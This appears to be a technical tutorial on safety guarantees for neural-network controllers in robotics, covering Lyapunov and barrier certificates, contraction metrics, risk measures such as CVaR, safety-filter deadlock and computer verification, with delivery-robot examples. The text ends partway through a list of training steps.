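# Safety guarantees for learned controllers, and how they complement risk-aware planning and control

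## Stability, safety and risk in a learned controller

A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network trained on data, that turns the measured state of a machine into a command such as a wheel speed or a steering angle. Engineers have traditionally derived such rules by hand from a physical model of the machine, often with a proof of how the machine would behave. Training doesn't produce such a proof, and much recent work in control theory tries to supply one, mostly through a *certificate*, a function of the machine's state whose checked properties prove something about every trajectory in a region. Nobody can predict exactly what a machine will encounter in real use, so a separate literature on risk-aware planning and control develops methods that give explicit weight to rare, serious outcomes when choosing what to do.

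Delivery robots are a useful example because they are slow, numerous and surrounded by people. Coco Robotics, a Californian company, has built more than 1,000 of them and counts over a million miles travelled (Musa, *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations*, 2026).

### One command through a delivery robot

Suppose a robot is travelling along a sidewalk when a pedestrian steps out of a doorway eight metres ahead. The robot takes raw measurements with cameras and, on some models, radar and lidar (ranging by laser). *Perception* software uses these to estimate the robot's position, the line of the kerb, and the pedestrian's speed. *Prediction* extends the pedestrian's movement a few seconds into the future, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The *planner* then selects a path for the robot, such as a curve to the left that leaves a metre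 to spare. Many times a second, the *controller* compares the robot's state with that path and computes a command for the wheels. The command may have to pass through a *safety filter* before it reaches the motors. The filter leaves the command unchanged if it is provably safe and otherwise changes it as little as possible. The cycle then repeats with new measurements.

Real machines divide the work differently. Dot, DoorDash's delivery robot, weighs 350 pounds, travels at up to 20 mph, and carries eight external cameras, four radars and three lidars. *Engineering Autonomy for Local Commerce* (Tang and Rege, 2025) describes learned models that anticipate other road users and work out how to drive, with a search algorithm as a "safety net". The paper offers no theorem about the search, so "safety net" may not mean a filter in the strict sense above. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale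 Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives more of the work to a single network. Its policy (the usual word for a controller in machine learning) turns camera images and GPS readings into a series of waypoints, which a lower-level controller must still turn into wheel commands.

Most current designs use learning for perception and prediction, but they differ in how much of the planner and controller is also learned. This division matters for any proof, because a theorem about the controller assumes that the estimated state is correct. If perception places a pedestrian a metre from where she is standing, the theorem applies only to the estimated scene.

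### Why training alone gives no guarantee

In reinforcement learning, the controller tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts it to increase the average total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k r(x_k,u_k)\right]$. Here $r$ is the numerical reward for issuing command $u_k$ in state $x_k$, and $\gamma$, a number below one, gives later rewards less weight. A collision counts only as a penalty in this total. If it subtracts 1,000 points and happens once in 100,000 deliveries, it lowers the average by a hundredth of a point, which a slightly quicker route can offset. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), tabulates the guarantees that come with each family of methods and lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the machine. The tutorial also describes a network trained to swing up and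 balance a pole on a moving cart. Adding a safety filter, which supplied the guarantee the network lacked, kept the cart within its position limits during training and reduced the number of trials needed.

The other common method, imitation learning, fits the network to recordings of an expert, often a person driving the robot by remote control. Errors compound because a small mistake carries the robot slightly off the recorded paths, where the network has less data to go on and makes a larger mistake. He et al. point out that driving logs consist mostly of uneventful travel and seldom include a recovery. They therefore bend recorded paths sideways and back along a sine curve, synthesise the camera images the robot would have captured from the displaced position, and pair them with the correcting manoeuvre. This improved the policy's performance on real sidewalks but does not guarantee any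 bound on its errors.

The difficulty is theoretical as well as practical. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs a family of problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance to the machine dies away exponentially fast. Even so, the best smooth, deterministic imitator errs in use by at least $\exp(\Omega(H))$ times the best achievable error on the expert's data. This factor grows exponentially with $H$, the number of steps to imitate.

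The proof sets up two possible machines, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own machine but would destabilise the other, and there are too few recordings to show which machine is real. Sending no commands would be stable on both machines but would not imitate either expert. A network that does imitate will destabilise one of the two machines, where small errors then multiply.

Networks can escape this construction if they output several commands at a time or draw commands from a diffusion model, which generates its output by removing noise in steps. Plain imitation also works if the expert stabilises the machine and the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's path. Without that spread, and with a machine that may itself be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings avoids the exponential growth. A low training error therefore does not guarantee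 safety without further assumptions about the machine or the data, though these results do not predict that a given robot will fail.

### Stability and safety

The *state* $x_k$ is the list of numbers that describes the machine at step $k$, such as position, heading and speed. A *disturbance* $w_k$ is anything besides the current state and the command $u_k$ that affects the next state, such as a gust or wet leaves, and usually also the error in the engineers' model. The next state is $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$. Connecting the controller $\pi$ to the machine gives the *closed loop*, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k), w_k)$. The theorems in this field concern the closed loop, so using the same network on a heavier robot requires a new proof.

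A goal state $\bar{x}$ is *stable* if a machine that starts close to it stays close, and *asymptotically stable* if the machine also converges to it, $\|x_k - \bar{x}\| \to 0$. In work on learned controllers, "stable" usually means asymptotically stable. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the machine converges to the goal, $\{x_0 : x_k \to \bar{x}\}$. In a steady wind, the robot will hover near its goal and never quite settle. *Input-to-state stability* covers such cases by bounding the remaining error in terms of the size of the largest disturbance.

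*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) defines *safety* as never entering an unsafe set $\mathcal{X}_u$ of states: $x_k \notin \mathcal{X}_u$ for all $k$. A robot can be outside that set now and still be unable to avoid entering it. Consider a robot that can brake but not swerve, five metres from a wall and moving at 9 metres per second, roughly Dot's top speed. It hasn't hit anything yet, but if its brakes take off 4 metres per second each second, it needs about ten metres to stop, and no command can prevent the crash.

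Proving safety therefore means finding a *forward invariant set*, a set $\mathcal{S}$ of states that a trajectory never leaves once inside: $x_0 \in \mathcal{S}$ implies $x_k \in \mathcal{S}$ for all later $k$. For the braking robot, such a set consists of the states in which the stopping distance is no longer than the gap to the wall, $v^2/(2a) \le d$, where $v$ is the speed, $a$ the braking rate and $d$ the gap. Ignoring the delay between steps, a filter that applies full brakes as soon as the two sides are equal keeps the robot inside the set whatever the network proposes. On a wet surface that halves $a$, the stopping distance doubles and the filter acts too late.

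A controller can have either stability or safety without the other. Suppose a controller halves the robot's straight-line distance to its goal at every step. From eight metres, the distances are 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on towards zero, so the goal is asymptotically stable from anywhere. If a wall crosses the robot's path three metres short of the goal, the modelled robot passes through it between its second and third positions. The stability proof still holds because the model $f$ doesn't include the wall. A real robot would hit the wall, which would show that $f$ was the wrong model. Conversely, a robot with its brakes locked is safe from every wall but never reaches the goal.

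A standard controller designed for both stability and safety treats safety as a hard requirement and allows progress towards the goal to stop when the two conflict. Dawson and colleagues warn that it can deadlock when no safe direction leads nearer to the goal, as when a robot faces the middle of a wide wall. The two properties are also proved with different certificates. Stability is shown by a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls until the machine reaches its goal, and safety by a barrier function, which marks out a set that trajectories cannot leave.

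### Worst case, average and tail

All these definitions leave open how to treat the disturbances. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) sorts the literature into three approaches, and *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) uses the same scheme for robots. The first approach judges a controller by its worst possible outcome, the second by its average outcome, and the third by something in between, now often the average over a worst fraction of outcomes.

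An invented example shows how much the choice of risk measure matters. A robot can take a shortcut across a building site, which takes 60 seconds in 99 runs out of 100 and 1,000 seconds when it jams. It can take a detour, which takes 90 seconds in all but one run in 10,000, when it takes 2,000. Or it can refuse the job, which counts as 500 seconds. The shortcut has the lowest average, at 69 seconds against 90 for the detour. A planner that minimises the worst case refuses the job, because either route can take more than 500 seconds. Over the worst 5% of runs, the shortcut averages 248 seconds and the detour 94, so a planner that minimises this tail average takes the detour.

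The worst-case approach has a strong record in aerospace. According to Wang and Chapman, it suits problems where engineers can bound the disturbances with some confidence, the bounds do not shift unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. All of these conditions are hard to meet on a crowded sidewalk. Akella and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot in a disaster zone, which may find no acceptable path through the rubble if it plans for the worst case. *RCSP* (2026), a paper on robot navigation among moving obstacles, points out that when a planner estimates the worst case from a handful of simulated futures, a single outlier determines a command's score.

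An average discards everything about the distribution of costs except its mean. Akella and colleagues count the probability of failure as an average too, because it is the mean of a quantity that equals one when the failure occurs and zero otherwise. A planner that minimises only the probability of a collision therefore treats a collision that causes a scrape the same as one that breaks someone's leg.

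The usual tail measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst stated fraction of outcomes. It seems a sensible compromise for a single decision, but *Beyond Expectation* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to optimise over a sequence of decisions. One reason is time inconsistency, which means that a plan that was best when the robot set out may no longer be best by the same measure halfway along, even if nothing unexpected has happened. The best command can also depend on the costs so far as well as on the current state. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that one popular way of breaking the problem into steps cannot yield a single policy that is best at every level of caution. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) criticises the standard training method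 for its low sample efficiency. If only the worst five practice runs in a hundred contribute to each adjustment, for example, the other ninety-five go unused. These difficulties apply to finding the best policy. Measuring the tail cost of an existing controller is easier, though it still takes enough bad runs to average over.

### The form of a guarantee

Wang and Chapman use "theoretical guarantee" for a statement that holds under specific assumptions, a definition that fits the whole field. A guarantee consists of a claim, the set of situations it covers, the assumptions it depends on, and sometimes a probability. For the braking robot, a guarantee might be that the robot never touches the wall (the claim) from any state in which the stopping distance fits the gap (the set), provided that the brakes deliver a deceleration of at least 4 metres per second per second and the measured gap never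 exceeds the true one (the assumptions). This guarantee includes no probability because it covers every disturbance that the assumptions allow.

Often only weaker guarantees are available. One example is that the robot avoids the wall with probability at least 99%, given a distribution for the state of the surface. The 99% could be the chance of avoiding the wall on each trip or the chance that the engineers drew representative test data, which are different claims. Schoellig and colleagues describe a still looser guarantee, common in reinforcement learning, that limits the expected total of safety violations. Individual runs can end in a collision even when this limit holds.

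Six kinds of evidence can stand behind statements of this form.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A property of every trajectory from a stated set, if certain conditions hold | The model of the machine; someone still has to check the conditions |
| Computer-checked proof | That a particular trained network meets those conditions throughout a region | The same model, and correct checking software |
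| Calculated risk | The probability of failure, or the tail cost, of a plan or controller | The assumed distribution of disturbances |
| Bound from samples | A limit on errors or failures that holds with a chosen probability | New situations resembling the sampled ones |
| Experiment | What the machine did in the trials | How closely the trials resemble service |
| Service record | How often harm occurred over the distance covered | Complete reporting, enough distance, and a system that has not changed since |

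## What the certificate theorems prove

A certificate is a function of the state that reduces a question about every possible trajectory to a condition on individual states. Testing whether a robot settles at its goal from every starting point would require infinitely many runs, each continuing forever. With a certificate, engineers need only show that the function changes in the required direction over one step, at every state in a region. The network can be arbitrarily complicated, because the condition involves only its output at each state. Finding a certificate for a trained network and checking it by computer is a separate problem.

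### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function $V$ gives each state a number that behaves like an energy. It has to satisfy three conditions in a region around the goal $\bar{x}$:

$$V(\bar{x}) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq \bar{x}, \qquad V(x_{k+1}) \le V(x_k).$$

The function $V$ is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and never rises from one step to the next. In continuous time the third condition becomes $\dot{V} \le 0$, where $\dot{V}$ is the rate of change of $V$ along a trajectory. Under these conditions the goal is stable. If $V$ falls strictly at every state other than the goal, the goal is asymptotically stable.

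A robot on a straight line is $x$ metres from its goal and updates its speed command $u$ every tenth of a second, so $x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.1u_k$. The controller $u = -x$ gives $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k$, so each step multiplies the distance by 0.9 and $V = x^2$ by 0.81. If the robot starts eight metres away, it is 7.2 metres from the goal after one step, 6.48 after two, and within 0.8 after 22.

The same $V$ certifies many other controllers. $V$ falls whenever $|x + 0.1u| < |x|$, which holds for any command that points towards the goal and is smaller than $20|x|$. The formula's proof of convergence also applies to any continuous network whose outputs stay within this range and equal zero at the goal. A command of $-25x$ is outside the range. It moves the robot past the goal to $-1.5x$, which is further away than where it started, and $V$ grows by a factor of 2.25.

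The proof uses *sublevel sets*, $\{x : V(x) \le c\}$, the states whose energy is at most $c$. If a sublevel set is bounded and lies inside the region where the conditions hold, a trajectory that starts in the set stays there, because $V$ starts at or below $c$ and never rises. Such a set is called forward invariant. Smaller values of $c$ give smaller sets around the goal, so a machine that starts close enough to the goal stays within any required distance of it, which is what stability means.

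Convergence requires a further argument. If $V$ falls at every step and can't go below zero, it approaches some limit $L$. If $L$ were positive, the trajectory would stay among states with $L \le V \le c$, which exclude the goal. In a continuous closed loop, $V$ would fall there by at least some fixed amount per step and eventually drop below zero, which is impossible. So $L$ is zero, and the state approaches the goal.

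The theorem covers only the largest sublevel set that fits inside the checked region. A robot that starts elsewhere in the region can leave it even while $V$ is falling, by crossing the edge at a point where $V$ is lower than at the start. The certified set is therefore usually smaller than the checked region, and often much smaller than the true region of attraction.

Asymptotic stability also sets no deadline. The exponential version, which Dawson and colleagues state for continuous time, adds one by requiring positive constants $k_1, k_2, k_3$ and $a$ such that

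$$k_1\|x-\bar{x}\|^a \le V(x) \le k_2\|x-\bar{x}\|^a, \qquad \dot{V} \le -k_3\|x-\bar{x}\|^a.$$

The upper bound on $V$ turns the decrease into a proportional one, $\dot{V} \le -(k_3/k_2)V$, so $V$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-(k_3/k_2)t}$. The lower bound turns a small $V$ back into a short distance. Together they give

$$\|x(t)-\bar{x}\| \le (k_2/k_1)^{1/a}\, e^{-k_3t/(ak_2)}\, \|x(0)-\bar{x}\|.$$

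The robot on the line has the discrete counterpart of this property, with its distance shrinking by $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$ per step.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h$ marks the safe set by its sign. Most authors take $h \ge 0$ as safe, though Dawson and colleagues use the opposite convention. Mitio Nagumo published the underlying theorem in German in 1942, and Menner and Lavretsky (2024) provide an English version in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) state the theorem in *Control Barrier Functions* as saying that the set $\{h \ge 0\}$ is forward invariant exactly when $\dot{h} \ge 0$ at every state on its boundary. This condition keeps trajectories in the set because a continuous trajectory can leave only by passing through $h = 0$, where $h$ is not decreasing.

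The theorem also requires the slope of $h$ to be non-zero on the boundary. Without this requirement, the function $h = x^3$ would wrongly certify the half-line $x \ge 0$. A state moving left through zero has $\dot{h} = 3x^2\dot{x} = 0$ at the crossing, so it satisfies the boundary condition even though it leaves the set. Ames and colleagues point out that an earlier paper on control barrier functions relied on the slope condition without stating it.

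Current work extends the condition from the boundary to the whole set:

$$\dot{h}(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, often simply $\kappa h$ for a positive constant $\kappa$. The margin $h$ may shrink, but ever more slowly as it runs out. With $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$ it stays above $h(0)e^{-\kappa t}$ and never reaches zero. If noise pushes the machine slightly outside the set, the right-hand side becomes positive and the condition forces $h$ back up. Some earlier definitions required $\dot{h} \ge 0$ everywhere, which would forbid a robot ever to move closer to a wall. Ames and colleagues show that little is lost by using the newer condition: for a closed and bounded safe set with a non-zero slope on its boundary, any controller that keeps the set invariant satisfies it for some $\alpha$.

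For the braking robot, the margin is the gap minus the stopping distance, $h = d - v^2/(2a)$. If the robot brakes at rate $u$, then $\dot{h} = v(u/a - 1)$, and the condition becomes $u \ge a(1 - \kappa h/v)$. At a speed of 4 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of $a = 4$ m/s² and $\kappa = 1$ per second, the stopping distance is 2 m. The condition requires no braking at a gap of 6 m, at least 3 m/s² at 3 m, and full braking at 2 m. The robot therefore slows progressively, whereas a filter that acts only on the boundary would apply full braking suddenly when the margin reached zero.

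In discrete time a state can jump across the boundary, so the condition has to constrain the next state directly. Schoellig and colleagues use $h(x_{k+1}) - h(x_k) \ge -\alpha(h(x_k))$ with $\alpha(r) \le r$. If $h(x_k) \ge 0$, then $h(x_{k+1}) \ge h(x_k) - \alpha(h(x_k)) \ge 0$. This proves safety only at the sampled instants, so a fast robot with a slow controller could still clip a thin obstacle between them.

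### Contraction metrics

A planner usually gives the controller a path $x^*(t)$ and the commands $u^*(t)$ that would follow it if there were no disturbances or model errors. A contraction metric certifies that neighbouring trajectories of the closed loop converge, so a robot that strays from its path returns to it.

The metric is a matrix $M(x)$ that assigns a positive squared length, $\delta^\top M\delta$, to any small displacement $\delta$ between two trajectories. For a closed loop $\dot{x} = f(x)$ and a rate $\lambda > 0$, the condition is

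$$\dot{M} + M\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\! M \preceq -2\lambda M.$$

The sign $\preceq$ means that, for every vector $\delta$, multiplying both sides by $\delta^\top$ on the left and $\delta$ on the right gives a true inequality between ordinary numbers. A small displacement $\delta$ evolves as $\dot{\delta} = (\partial f/\partial x)\delta$, so the left side becomes the rate of change of its squared length. The length therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Two trajectories further apart can be joined by a curve, and because every short piece of the curve shrinks at least this fast, the whole curve does too.

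In *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, Sun, Jha and Fan (2020) train two neural networks together, a controller and a metric. They design the controller to issue exactly the planned command whenever the robot is on the planned path. The path is then a trajectory of the closed-loop system, and if the contraction condition holds, all other trajectories converge to it. The guarantee applies to any path the robot could follow in principle, so the planner can propose a new path without a new proof.

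The condition also limits the tracking error when a disturbance pushes the state off course at a rate of at most $\bar{d}$. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, derive the bound

$$\|x(t)-x^*(t)\| \le \frac{R_0}{\sqrt{\underline{m}}}\,e^{-\lambda t} + \frac{\bar{d}}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{\overline{m}}{\underline{m}}}\,\bigl(1-e^{-\lambda t}\bigr).$$

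Here $R_0$ is the initial error measured in the metric, and $\underline{m}$ and $\overline{m}$ are lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of $M$, which describe how unevenly it stretches different directions. Suppose gusts push a robot sideways at up to 0.3 metres per second, $\lambda$ is 2 per second and the ratio $\overline{m}/\underline{m}$ is 4. Once the initial error has died away, the robot stays within 0.3 metres of its path, so a one-metre planning margin is more than enough. Tsukamoto and colleagues treat the error of an imperfectly trained network as another disturbance, which makes the bound proportional to that error.

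Contraction doesn't imply that the system settles anywhere. For example, all trajectories of $\dot{x} = -x + e^t$ converge to one another while growing without limit. A failed contraction condition also doesn't show that a controller is bad. Sun and colleagues saw every simulated trajectory converge even though the inequality failed at some states. Another metric might have proved convergence, or those runs might have converged even if no metric satisfied the condition.

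### Bounded and random disturbances

Suppose that something moves the robot on the line by an extra $w_k$ at each step, so that $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + w_k$. It no longer converges to its goal. If $w_k$ never exceeds 5 centimetres in either direction, then

$$|x_k| \le 0.9^k|x_0| + 10 \times 0.05,$$

and the robot ends up within half a metre of the goal. This is input-to-state stability. The general definition has the same two parts, a term that fades with time and a term that depends on the largest disturbance so far:

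$$\|x_k-\bar{x}\| \le \beta(\|x_0-\bar{x}\|,k) + \gamma\Bigl(\sup_{j<k}\|w_j\|\Bigr).$$

The matching Lyapunov condition requires $V$ to fall at each step by at least $\rho(\|x_k-\bar{x}\|) - \sigma(\|w_k\|)$, where $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are increasing functions that start at zero. $V$ therefore falls when the state is far from the goal, where $\rho$ is larger than $\sigma$, but may rise when the state is close to it. As a result, the state is guaranteed to converge only to a neighbourhood of the goal, rather than to the goal itself. This guarantee holds for every sequence of disturbances within the bound, including one that an adversary picks.

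Disturbances similarly weaken the guarantee a barrier function gives. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed machine stays inside an enlarged version of the safe set. If each step may cut the margin $h$ by a tenth, and a disturbance may take off another 5 centimetres, then $h$ can fall as low as $-0.5$, which is half a metre into the forbidden zone. A designer who knows the bound can model the obstacle as half a metre larger, or require the barrier condition to hold under the worst permitted disturbance.

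Often nobody can name a largest disturbance, only a distribution. The stochastic Lyapunov condition therefore constrains the expected next value of $V$, given the present state $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_{\text{next}})] \le V(x) - \ell(x) + c,$$

where $\ell$ is positive away from the goal and $c \ge 0$ is a residual constant. Schoellig and colleagues give the consequence: the long-run average of $\ell(x_k)$ is at most $c$. Let the disturbances on the line be independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. With $V = x^2$, the condition holds for $\ell = 0.19x^2$ and $c = 0.0025$. The long-run average of $x^2$ is then at most 0.013, a typical error of about 11 centimetres.

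That is much smaller than half a metre, but it describes an average over time and over runs and doesn't limit any particular run. With normally distributed noise, the robot will eventually stray further than any given distance. The goal is asymptotically stable in expectation if $c$ is zero, which in practice means that the noise fades out as the robot approaches the goal.

*Supermartingale certificates* are used to prove properties that hold with probability 1. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present one. A *ranking* supermartingale is a function $V \ge 0$ whose expected value falls by at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ per step everywhere outside a target region. Since $V$ can't become negative, the machine reaches the region from its starting state $x_0$ with probability 1, after at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ steps on average. If it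 cannot leave the region afterwards, this proves convergence to the region with probability 1. The guarantee is for a region rather than a point, doesn't bound how long an individual run takes, and depends on the assumed distribution of the noise.

The proviso matters for a system such as a balanced pendulum, which a small knock may tip out of the upright region again. In *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) set out to remove the proviso. Their *stabilizing* ranking supermartingale $V$ must fall in expectation wherever it is at least some level $M$, and outside the target region it must exceed $M$ by more than it can change in one step. They argue that a machine with $V \le M$ then ever leaves the region with probability at most some $p < 1$, so the probability of $N$ departures is at most $p^N$,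 which tends to zero as $N$ grows.

The conditions as stated are not quite enough. One counterexample is a robot that moves one metre towards its goal with probability 0.6 and one metre away with probability 0.4, except at the goal itself, where it always moves one metre away. With $V$ equal to the distance to the goal and $M = 1$, all the conditions hold for the region within three metres of the goal. But four moves away in a row take the robot out of the region from any position in it, and the chance of this in any four moves is at least 2.5%. Over an endless run, the robot therefore leaves the region infinitely often.

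The argument omits what $V$ does below $M$, where the conditions allow it to rise in expectation. If the conditions also prevented this rise, the proof would work, because a non-negative supermartingale climbs from a level $a$ to a higher level $b$ with probability at most $a/b$. But this added condition is demanding. No disturbance may raise $V$ where it is at its lowest, so the region must contain a smaller set that the machine cannot leave. If the noise is unbounded and never fades, the robot cannot stay on its line permanently, whatever certificate is used.

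### Using both certificates in a filter

So far the controller has been fixed. A *control Lyapunov function* is a function $V$ for which, at every state, at least one available command makes $V$ fall fast enough. A *control barrier function* is a function $h$ for which at least one available command satisfies the barrier condition. Each certifies that a suitable controller exists and determines which commands are acceptable at every state. Ames and colleagues credit the Lyapunov version to Artstein and Sontag.

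For many vehicles and robots the command enters the equations of motion linearly, $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$. Then $\dot{V}$ and $\dot{h}$ are linear in $u$ too, and each condition admits the commands on one side of a flat boundary. Choosing the admissible command closest to the network's proposal $\pi(x)$ is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve many times a second. A filter that protects both properties solves

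$$\min_{u,\,s}\ \|u-\pi(x)\|^2 + p s^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{V} \le -\gamma(V) + s, \qquad \dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how fast $V$ should fall. The slack variable $s$ lets $V$ fall more slowly than planned, or even rise, at a price that the constant $p$ sets.

The program needs slack because the two conditions can conflict. In the adaptive cruise control that Ames and colleagues describe, $V$ measures how far a car is from its chosen speed, and $h$ is the distance to the car in front minus a minimum time gap multiplied by the speed. Behind a slow lorry, there may be no command that both brings the car up to its chosen speed and preserves the gap. Without slack, the program would then have no solution, and the car would get no command. The slack is on the $V$ condition because relaxing that condition makes the journey longer, whereas relaxing the barrier condition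 would permit a collision.

Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) note in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* that the relaxed program always has a solution if $h$ is a valid control barrier function, but no longer guarantees that the machine converges to its goal.

### Deadlock

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show that a robot can get stuck even in a simple setting. The robot can move in any direction in a plane and has to reach the origin while avoiding one round obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at $(0, 3)$. The quadratic program that controls it is designed to reduce $V = 3x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2$. A robot that starts at $(4, 4)$, well clear of the obstacle, never reaches the origin and instead converges to $(0, 4.5)$, a point on the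 far side of the obstacle.

At that point $V$ is about 10.1. Sliding 0.3 to either side along the obstacle would raise it to about 10.3, so the robot does not go round. With the rounder function $V = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, the same slide would lower $V$, and only a robot that approached exactly head-on would stop.

A filter can cause the same trouble even if the original controller reaches the goal from everywhere. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove that the resting points a filter adds all lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the controller pushes straight at the obstacle and the filter's correction exactly cancels it. Their positions do not depend on $\alpha$ or on which function $h$ describes the set. In a plane with one bounded obstacle, and under mild conditions, the number of such points is odd, so there is at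 least one. The filter can also produce endless loops or trajectories that run off to infinity, and the safety theorem still holds in all these cases.

An obstacle in the middle of the space makes some deadlock unavoidable for this kind of filter. According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), the best possible outcome is a single unstable resting point, where even a very small disturbance is enough to move the robot away. The paper adds that the choice of controller or barrier can shrink the set of starting states that lead to a stable resting point.

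Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Changing the program.** Tan and Dimarogonas modify it to remove every unwanted resting point in the interior of the safe set and one type on its boundary. Other types on the boundary can remain.
- **Changing the Lyapunov function.** Reis and colleagues rotate $V$ as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the direction of steepest descent never points straight into it. In their simulations every robot then reached the goal. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) computes a $V$ that is compatible with the barriers from the start, for linear machines and some simple nonlinear ones.
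- **Adding memory.** *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) reviews controllers with a logic variable, which can record a decision to pass on the left and so prevent dithering between the two sides.
- **Planning a route.** The same paper describes a method that searches for a path along which both certificates can hold at once, which moves the problem from the filter to the planner.

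*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions on the filter's settings under which the goal stays exponentially stable from every starting state, for linear systems with flat boundaries. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) finds that several constraints together can still trap a robot or make it diverge. A robot on a sidewalk faces several constraints, including a kerb, a wall and pedestrians. According to *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026), nobody had fully described how filtered systems behave as of October 2026, even for the simplest classes. Engineers who add a filter to a certified controller therefore have to prove stability again for the combination.

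### Assumptions the theorems share

**The theorems assume known dynamics or a bound on the model's error.** Every condition above contains $f$, the model of the machine. If the model's error is bounded, engineers can treat it as a disturbance and accept a larger neighbourhood or a wider margin. The bound has to hold throughout the certified region, including at states where nobody has collected data. When a robot carries a heavy load of groceries, the error may exceed the bound.

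A filter can only compute $h$ from an estimate of the state. If the braking robot estimates its speed at 4 metres per second when its real speed is 4.4, it allows two metres to stop but needs 2.42. Designers can subtract the worst-case effect of such errors from $h$ if they know how large the errors can be.

**Sufficient actuator authority.** By definition, a control barrier function requires a suitable command that the motors and brakes can deliver. The distance to a wall fails this test because it leaves out the stopping distance. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) observes that engineers generally cannot make all collision-free states invariant and must use a subset. Ames and colleagues construct such a subset by choosing an evasive manoeuvre and defining $h$ as the smallest clearance the machine would have while carrying it out. For full braking in front of a wall, this gives $d - v^2/(2a)$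 again. If designers ignore actuator limits, the filter's optimization problem can have no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, give tests that rule this out over a region for linear machines with flat safety boundaries.

A barrier theorem proves that the machine stays out of the set that its designers or perception software marked as unsafe, so the guarantee depends on marking that set correctly. If the cameras miss a glass door, the door is not in the set. Around pedestrians, the unsafe set moves, and the barrier condition must include their motion as well as the robot's. A proof that assumes a top walking speed of 2 metres per second doesn't cover a child who runs faster than that.

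## How a computer checks a learned controller

A certificate's conditions have to hold at every state in a region, but a region contains infinitely many states, so a program can't check them one by one. A *verifier* is a program that computes a bound on a network's output over a whole box of states. If the bound satisfies the condition, so does every state in the box. Engineers run the verifier before deployment, on a finished network and a written model of the machine.

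### Why zero training loss is no proof

Training penalises a network for violating the certificate conditions at sampled states. When the penalty reaches zero, the conditions hold at those samples. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) note in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* that engineers must still verify the conditions over the whole region.

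The robot on a straight line shows what can go wrong between samples. Its controller should issue the command $u = -x$, and its certificate is $V = x^2$. Suppose a network issues this command except between 2 and 3 metres from the goal, where three stray neurons add a triangular bump that raises the command at the midpoint from $-2.5$ to $+1$. If the training samples lie at whole metres, $V$ falls at each one and the loss is zero. But a robot that starts 3 metres away moves to 2.7 metres, then 2.64, then 2.628, and comes to rest 2.625 metres from its goal, where the command is zero.

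Finer sampling would reveal this bump, but the number of samples soon becomes unmanageable as state variables are added. Ten samples per axis means 100 states for a pendulum, which has an angle and a speed, a million for a drone with six state variables, and 100 million for the eight-variable problem described below. Even ten per axis is coarse. Random samples can support a different kind of guarantee, one with a probability attached.

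### The training loop

Most methods train the controller and the certificate together, and alternate between finding violations and removing them. Researchers call this *counterexample-guided* training. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use a typical version on an inverted pendulum and on a vehicle that follows a circular path:

1. The controller network learns to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a standard hand-derived controller whose command is a fixed matrix times the state. Training from random networks often fails, because a random controller may make the machine unstable, and an unstable machine has no certificate to find.
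2. The certificate network learns to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions for this controller.
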